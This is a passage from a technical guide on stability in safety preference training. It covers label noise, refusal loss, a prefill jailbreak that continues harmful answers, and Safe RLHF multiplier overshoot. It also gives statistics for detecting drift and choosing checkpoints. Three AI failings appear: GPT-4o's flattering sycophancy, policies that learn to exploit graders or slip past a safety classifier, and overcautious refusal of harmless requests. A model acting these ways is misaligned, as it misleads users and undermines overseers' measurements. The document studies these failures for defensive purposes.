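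Fine-tuning on harmless data can also reduce refusals, as Fraser and colleagues found with ordinary instruction data. If such training lowered a model's log-odds of refusing any request by 2, refusals on the phone prompt would drop from 83% back to 40%, even though no training example mentioned surveillance.

Refusals may be easy to lose because they depend heavily on the first few words. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an attack that makes the model continue from the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Models trained with standard DPO completed the answer harmfully 34% to 60% of the time, compared with average rates of 10% to 38% on direct requests. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts. Staged-Competence lowered the rates under this attack to between 15% and 29%, and it suppressed harmful text well beyond the opening words. Kumar and colleagues did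 not then fine-tune the models on harmless data, so whether deeper suppression would survive such training is unknown.

Sparse safety data can also look like label noise. Fraud made up 2.5% of Kumar and colleagues' training prompts, and the models trained with DPO gave harmful responses to 36% of the fraud requests in the tests. For hate, harassment and violence, which made up 27% of the training prompts, the rate was 7%. Results also vary with the random seed. Across three seeds, the Qwen model trained with DPO had a standard deviation of 0.2 points in ranking accuracy but 10.3 points in harmful response rate on one benchmark.

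The table gives signs that can help to separate three of these causes.

| Cause | Safety labels in the training data | What training shows | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Often wrong | Harmful chosen responses gain probability | Relabel the safety pairs |
| Likelihood displacement | Can all be correct | Chosen and rejected responses both lose probability | Remove pairs with similar responses |
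| Harmless fine-tuning | May be absent | Refusals fall without any harmful training examples | Add safety examples |

To use these signs, a developer has to record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, because the margin between them doesn't show whether both are falling. The causes can also occur together, so changing one part of the data at a time and repeating the run with several seeds gives stronger evidence of which cause is responsible than the training curves alone.

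### Safety constraints that overshoot

A developer can train separate models for helpfulness and harm instead of combining both in one preference label. Safe RLHF, which Ji and colleagues applied to their dataset, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns from comparisons and from labels that classify each response as harmful or harmless. These labels make a score of zero the boundary between the two classes, which comparisons alone can't do.

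With $r$ as the reward, $c$ as the cost and $d$ as the highest acceptable average cost, training looks for

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Because $\lambda$ responds to past costs, it can overshoot. If the policy gives too many harmful answers, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost comes down to the limit. By then the penalty may be so strong that the policy refuses too often until $\lambda$ falls again.

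One policy parameter $x$ is enough to show when this happens. Suppose the average cost is $bx$, and the reward minus the KL penalty is $ax-kx^2/2$. With a learning rate $\eta$ for the policy and $\alpha$ for the multiplier, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(a-kx_t-b\lambda_t),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_t+\alpha(bx_t-d)\big).$$

If the constraint is active and $\eta k$ is below 2, small deviations oscillate when $\alpha>\eta k^2/(4b^2)$, and the oscillations grow when $\alpha>k/b^2$. With $k=b=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, the parameter settles without oscillating if $\alpha$ is at most 0.025, and oscillates with shrinking swings if $\alpha$ is between 0.025 and 1. Each swing is about a fifth as large as the one before at $\alpha=0.1$, and 70% as large at $\alpha=0.5$. If $x$ is the log-odds of a harmful answer and the target is 83% refusals, a policy with $\alpha=0.5$ that starts a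 swing at 64% refusals rises to 91% and then falls to 75%.

Updating the multiplier more slowly or strengthening the KL penalty reduces the swings. Without a penalty or other curvature, $k$ is zero and the finite steps spiral outward, like the self-play policies in the previous section. A checkpoint from such a run can look too harmful or too cautious depending on when the developer stops. These swings have a regular period, unlike random drift, and plotting $\lambda$ alongside the refusal rate should reveal them.

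Random errors in the cost make the multiplier fluctuate, and updating it more slowly averages them over more batches. Systematic errors change what the constraint permits. Suppose the cost is the share of responses that a classifier flags, and the limit is 5%. If the classifier misses 30% of harmful responses, the true rate can reach 7%. Training favours harmful responses that the classifier misses, so its miss rate may grow. At a miss rate of 90%, half of all responses could be harmful while the measured cost stays within the limit.

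Ji and colleagues report better results with separate labels. After Safe RLHF, their Llama 2-based model had a judged harmlessness win rate of 94.0% against its starting version, compared with 88.6% after ordinary RLHF on combined labels. Helpfulness also improved slightly more with Safe RLHF. Both the labels and the algorithm differ between these runs, and win rates for finished models don't show whether training oscillated. Kumar and colleagues cite a newer method, SafeDPO (2026), that builds explicit safety constraints into DPO. Its fixed loss has no multiplier to overshoot, but errors in the safety labels can still lead it to the wrong policy.

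### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night before starting a full rollback on April 28.

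The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (dated to April 29 by VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025), OpenAI also blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

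These accounts point mainly to systematic noise. Some ratings were surely misclicks, but with 500 million weekly users those would mostly cancel out, while a shared liking for agreement would not. The ratings may have accurately reported what users liked at that moment. The error would then have come from treating them as answers to a different question, as with "safer" and "safe".

Small changes in the weight of such a signal can have large effects. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, the combined gap is $1-3w$. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the gap from 0.1 to −0.2. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the share of candid answers falls from 73% to 12%. Several changes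 that each reduce the gap a little can together cause a similar drop, which would fit OpenAI's report that the changes had each looked beneficial on their own.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that removes only the feedback signal from the update, so how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The update also included newer data and changes to memory, and OpenAI says memory worsened sycophancy in some cases.

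The tests before launch missed the problem partly because one of them relied on similar feedback. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and measured ratings, preferences and usage. Users who like flattery would raise those measures just as they raised the reward. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were positive. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

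## Testing whether the finished policy is stable

Each of the four meanings of stable suggests a test. The developer can continue training and look for a trend, score the policy on an evaluation that doesn't share the training signal's errors, measure the spread of scores over the last checkpoints, and repeat the run with different seeds and labels. All four depend on how much a score varies when the policy hasn't changed.

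### How small a change a test can detect

Suppose a policy refuses 95% of 400 harmful prompts. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/400}$, or 1.1 percentage points. If the developer tests a later checkpoint on 400 different prompts and assumes the same refusal rate, the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 3-point fall is borderline. Using the later checkpoint's rate of 92% instead raises the standard error to 1.7 points, which further weakens the evidence of a real decline.

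Testing both checkpoints on the same prompts helps, because they usually fail on many of the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. If only the earlier checkpoint refuses a share $b$ of the prompts and only the later one refuses a share $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

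If the later checkpoint answers 16 prompts that the earlier one refused, and refuses 4 that the earlier one answered, the refusal rate again falls by 3 points. The standard error of the fall is now 1.1 points, so the fall is 2.7 standard errors.

Sampling several responses per prompt also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, four responses per prompt halve the variance, and sampling more can remove at most two thirds of the original variance. Rewordings of one request add less information than new requests, and treating them as independent can make the standard error far too small. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero.

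*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. On questions about whether a model seeks resources or influence for itself, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 400 prompts, that is about 4.3 points for independent samples and 3.1 for the paired example.

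Small safety tests can miss large changes. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could detect drifts only if they reached 11 to 23 points. Refusals fell from 87% to 79% after fine-tuning on correct medical advice, a drop the test couldn't distinguish from noise. Developers should report the largest change their test can't rule out. For example, if the paired difference is −1 point with a standard error of 1.1, the 90% interval still includes a fall of 2.8 points.

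### Continuing training to look for drift

The developer can check whether the policy has settled by training it for a few hundred more steps and testing it along the way. The learning rate has to stay above zero, because at zero the policy stops changing even if it was still drifting.

A line fitted through several checkpoints uses more of the data than a comparison of the first and last. If $m$ equally spaced scores have independent errors of size $s$, the fitted change over the whole period has a standard error of

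$$s\sqrt{\frac{12(m-1)}{m(m+1)}}.$$

With $s=1.1$ points, the standard error is 1.5 points for two checkpoints and 1.0 for eleven. A steady 3-point fall across eleven checkpoints is therefore almost three standard errors. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the error further.

Neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent, however. In the slow parameter from the earlier examples, each step keeps 99.9% of the previous deviation, so checkpoints 50 steps apart have a correlation of 95%, and random wandering can look like a trend. A short extension can also miss real drift, because 200 more steps cover only 18% of that parameter's remaining distance. Repeating the extension with other seeds helps distinguish drift from random wandering, since drift caused by the labels or the objective should usually go in the same direction in each run.

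Longer training can reveal instability, as two studies show. *WinDOM* (2026) trained models to locate items on a screen. Doubling the length of one GRPO run slowly lowered accuracy on familiar data but did not change accuracy on other data. *BuggyMLE* (2026) trained models to repair machine-learning code. A run on the hardest problems collapsed after step 400, the checkpoint the researchers had selected.

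### Comparing with an independent evaluation

A policy that has stopped changing may still be wrong. To check, the developer can ask people who didn't label the training data to judge new responses, grouped by topic. A more direct test is to train a second policy on carefully relabelled data, with the same number of pairs and the same settings. If the two policies differ more than runs with different seeds do, the original labels have probably changed where training settled.

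The evaluation should also cover the settings users can change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to the self-interest questions were about as well aligned as those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 points less often.

Training logs can show where to look for problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the two diverge, Verma advises checking each part of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. The table lists this pattern and others.

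| Pattern in the logs | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured reward rises while the independent evaluation falls | The policy exploits errors in the reward | Read the highest-scoring responses |
| KL rises while the independent evaluation stays flat | Behaviour changes without improving | Look for trends by topic |
| Entropy falls quickly and more groups get identical grades | Responses lose variety, possibly because of wrong answer keys | Compare responses within groups and check the keys |
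| Response length rises sharply | The reward favours length, or the policy reasons for longer | Compare rewards at similar lengths |
| Refusals fall only on harmful prompts | Safety labels or grades may be wrong | Audit them by topic |
| Refusals fall on harmful and harmless prompts | The policy complies more with every request | Check the share of safety examples |
| Refusals rise on harmful and harmless prompts | The policy has become too cautious | Read the refusals of harmless requests |

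A developer needs the refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts to interpret either one. If refusals rise from 95% to 97% on harmful prompts and from 4% to 12% on harmless ones, the safety score improves even though the policy is no better at telling the two apart.

### Choosing among the last checkpoints

The standard deviation of the last few scores combines real changes in the policy with measurement noise. Testing one checkpoint several times gives an estimate of the noise alone, and subtracting its variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of the real variation. Comparing every pair of checkpoints is a poor way to find changes because ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level two or three would look different by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to several models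 at once. The software library *evalci* (2026) can instead adjust the pairwise results for the number of comparisons.

Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints gives a steadier measure of a run's performance. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), this improved predictions of model rankings by 2.4%. But the average doesn't measure any single checkpoint, so the developer still has to choose or build a model to release.

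Reporting the highest score among several checkpoints exaggerates quality. If ten equally good checkpoints have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points above their true rate on average.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this bias in 75 training runs. The best and worst checkpoints within a run typically differed by 3.5 points. The researchers split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher on the questions used to choose it, but only 0.05 points higher on the others. Choosing by validation loss was 0.76 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. These were supervised runs, mostly on maths, so later checkpoints may be less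 reliable in reinforcement learning.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a method that needs no validation set:

1. During training, record the reward and the log-probability of every sampled answer.
2. For each checkpoint, take the questions from the preceding 100 steps.
3. Measure the model's uncertainty on each question by the average negative log-probability per token, averaged over its eight answers.
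4. Keep only the most uncertain few percent of questions, such as 3% for a weak model and 10% for a stronger one.
5. Average the rewards on those questions and choose the checkpoint with the highest result.

One study trained three models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer with GRPO on three maths datasets, using three seeds per setting, and tested them on four benchmarks. Its method for choosing a checkpoint gave the best or tied-best accuracy in 20 of 36 comparisons with other selection methods. Averaged over all 36, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.2 points.

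Most of that gain comes from the two benchmarks that provide the weakest evidence. The average gain was 2.8 points on AMC 2023, which has only about 50 problems, and 1.5 points on MATH-500, which Nguyen and colleagues also used to choose the percentage in step 4. On the other two benchmarks, the average gain was 0.4 points and roughly zero. The method also relies on the training reward, so if the policy has learned to exploit the grader on uncertain questions, the method may choose the checkpoint that exploits it most successfully.

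Early stopping is easier to justify when performance falls by much more than the noise, as in the *BuggyMLE* collapse. A sensible rule is to return to an earlier checkpoint only if an independent score stays clearly lower at several later checkpoints. Stopping early can also limit damage from a reward model that becomes misleading late in training, such as the one that overrated disguised instructions, but it can't fix a reward that favours harmful answers from the first step. The final score should come from prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

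### Repeating the run

Testing one model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't show what another training run would produce. The clearest evidence comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets, and put each model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the training examples. Each run consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

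Each of the 150 models answered about 3,200 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Using a single model to estimate the share of responses that weren't refusals across all models with the same pretraining data still gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models lowered it to 1.99. The pretraining data explained 49% of the variance between models, the base model 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples 19%. These figures imply a standard deviation of very roughly 2 points between safety-training runs on the same base model.

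Suppose seeds vary by that much around a 95% refusal rate. Testing one run on 400 prompts gives an estimate of the average over seeds with a standard error of 2.3 points. Using 40,000 prompts lowers the error only to 2.0. Testing four runs, each on a different set of 100 prompts, lowers it to 1.5 with the same 400 prompts in total. If the developer only wants to know whether one model is safe enough to release, the variation between seeds doesn't matter, and testing that model on more prompts is more useful than training more runs.

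Behaviour often varies more than accuracy, as in Kumar and colleagues' safety runs, but the spread differs widely between studies:

- Three GRPO runs in *WinDOM* differed by at most 0.9 points in accuracy.
- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that scores for cognitive biases varied somewhat more across three supervised runs than scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
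- In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), scores for political agreement varied less across three seeds after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, for all three models tested.

Some of the variation between runs can come from the evaluation itself. *OpenThoughts-Agent* evaluated its main checkpoint twice and attributed most of the variation on its smaller benchmarks to the evaluation rather than to training.

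Comparing two training methods takes more runs than most studies use. If scores across seeds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, detecting a difference of $\delta$ 80% of the time takes about $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs per method. With $\sigma=2$ points, a 2-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and a 4-point difference takes at least 4. Three runs also give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. If their standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ is about 1 to 13 points.

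Developers can compare two training methods with fewer runs if they use the same seeds for both and compare the results seed by seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a variant called VEPO, using the same three seeds for each. VEPO's maths accuracy was higher by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard error of the average difference is 0.1 points with pairing and about 0.4 without it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared scores before and after DPO for each of five seeds. One score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.010.

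To test the effect of label noise, the developer needs to vary the labeled data between runs, because runs that differ only in seed all use the same wrong labels. The developer can draw new training pairs, have different annotators label the same pairs, or randomly choose one of several existing votes for each pair. If the results vary more than they do across seeds, the policy depends on which labels were wrong. These tests don't detect errors that all the annotators share, so finding those requires an independent evaluation.

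### A worked decision

Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts. The developer trains it at a constant learning rate, and the last six checkpoints, 100 steps apart, refuse 95.0%, 92.0%, 91.5%, 94.5%, 95.5% and 91.5% of the same 400 prompts. The final checkpoint is 0.5 percentage points below the requirement, and the one before it is 3.5 points above.

The developer first tests the final checkpoint ten times. Its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 1.9 across the six checkpoints. Removing the measurement noise leaves a standard deviation of about 1.7 points from real differences between checkpoints. If the two original standard deviations had been equal, a larger test of the final checkpoint would have been enough to decide whether to accept it.

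The fitted trend over the six checkpoints is a fall of 0.6 points, but its standard error is 2.5, so the developer can conclude little from it. The developer trains for another 600 steps and tests six more checkpoints. Over all twelve, the fitted change is a rise of 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.7. A fall of more than about 3 points is now unlikely.

Next, the developer checks whether the policy is fluctuating around the right point. Reviewers relabel 200 safety pairs and find that 8% of the original labels are wrong, with no topic's error rate close to one half. They also read fresh responses on each topic and find no decline. If refusals had fallen steadily on privacy prompts, or if most of the privacy labels had been wrong, the developer would have returned to the data, because neither averaging nor annealing would correct the cause.

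The remaining problem is random movement between checkpoints, which the developer could reduce by averaging the checkpoints' weights or by lowering the learning rate. Averaging takes less compute because the developer has already saved the weights. The average of the last six checkpoints refuses 94% of the original prompts and still refuses 3% of harmless requests. If the averaged model had done worse than the separate checkpoints, the developer would have resumed training from the last checkpoint and lowered the learning rate to zero over a few hundred steps.

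The developer then tests the averaged model once on 1,000 new harmful prompts. It refuses 94.0%, with a 95% interval of 92.5% to 95.5%, so the developer accepts it.
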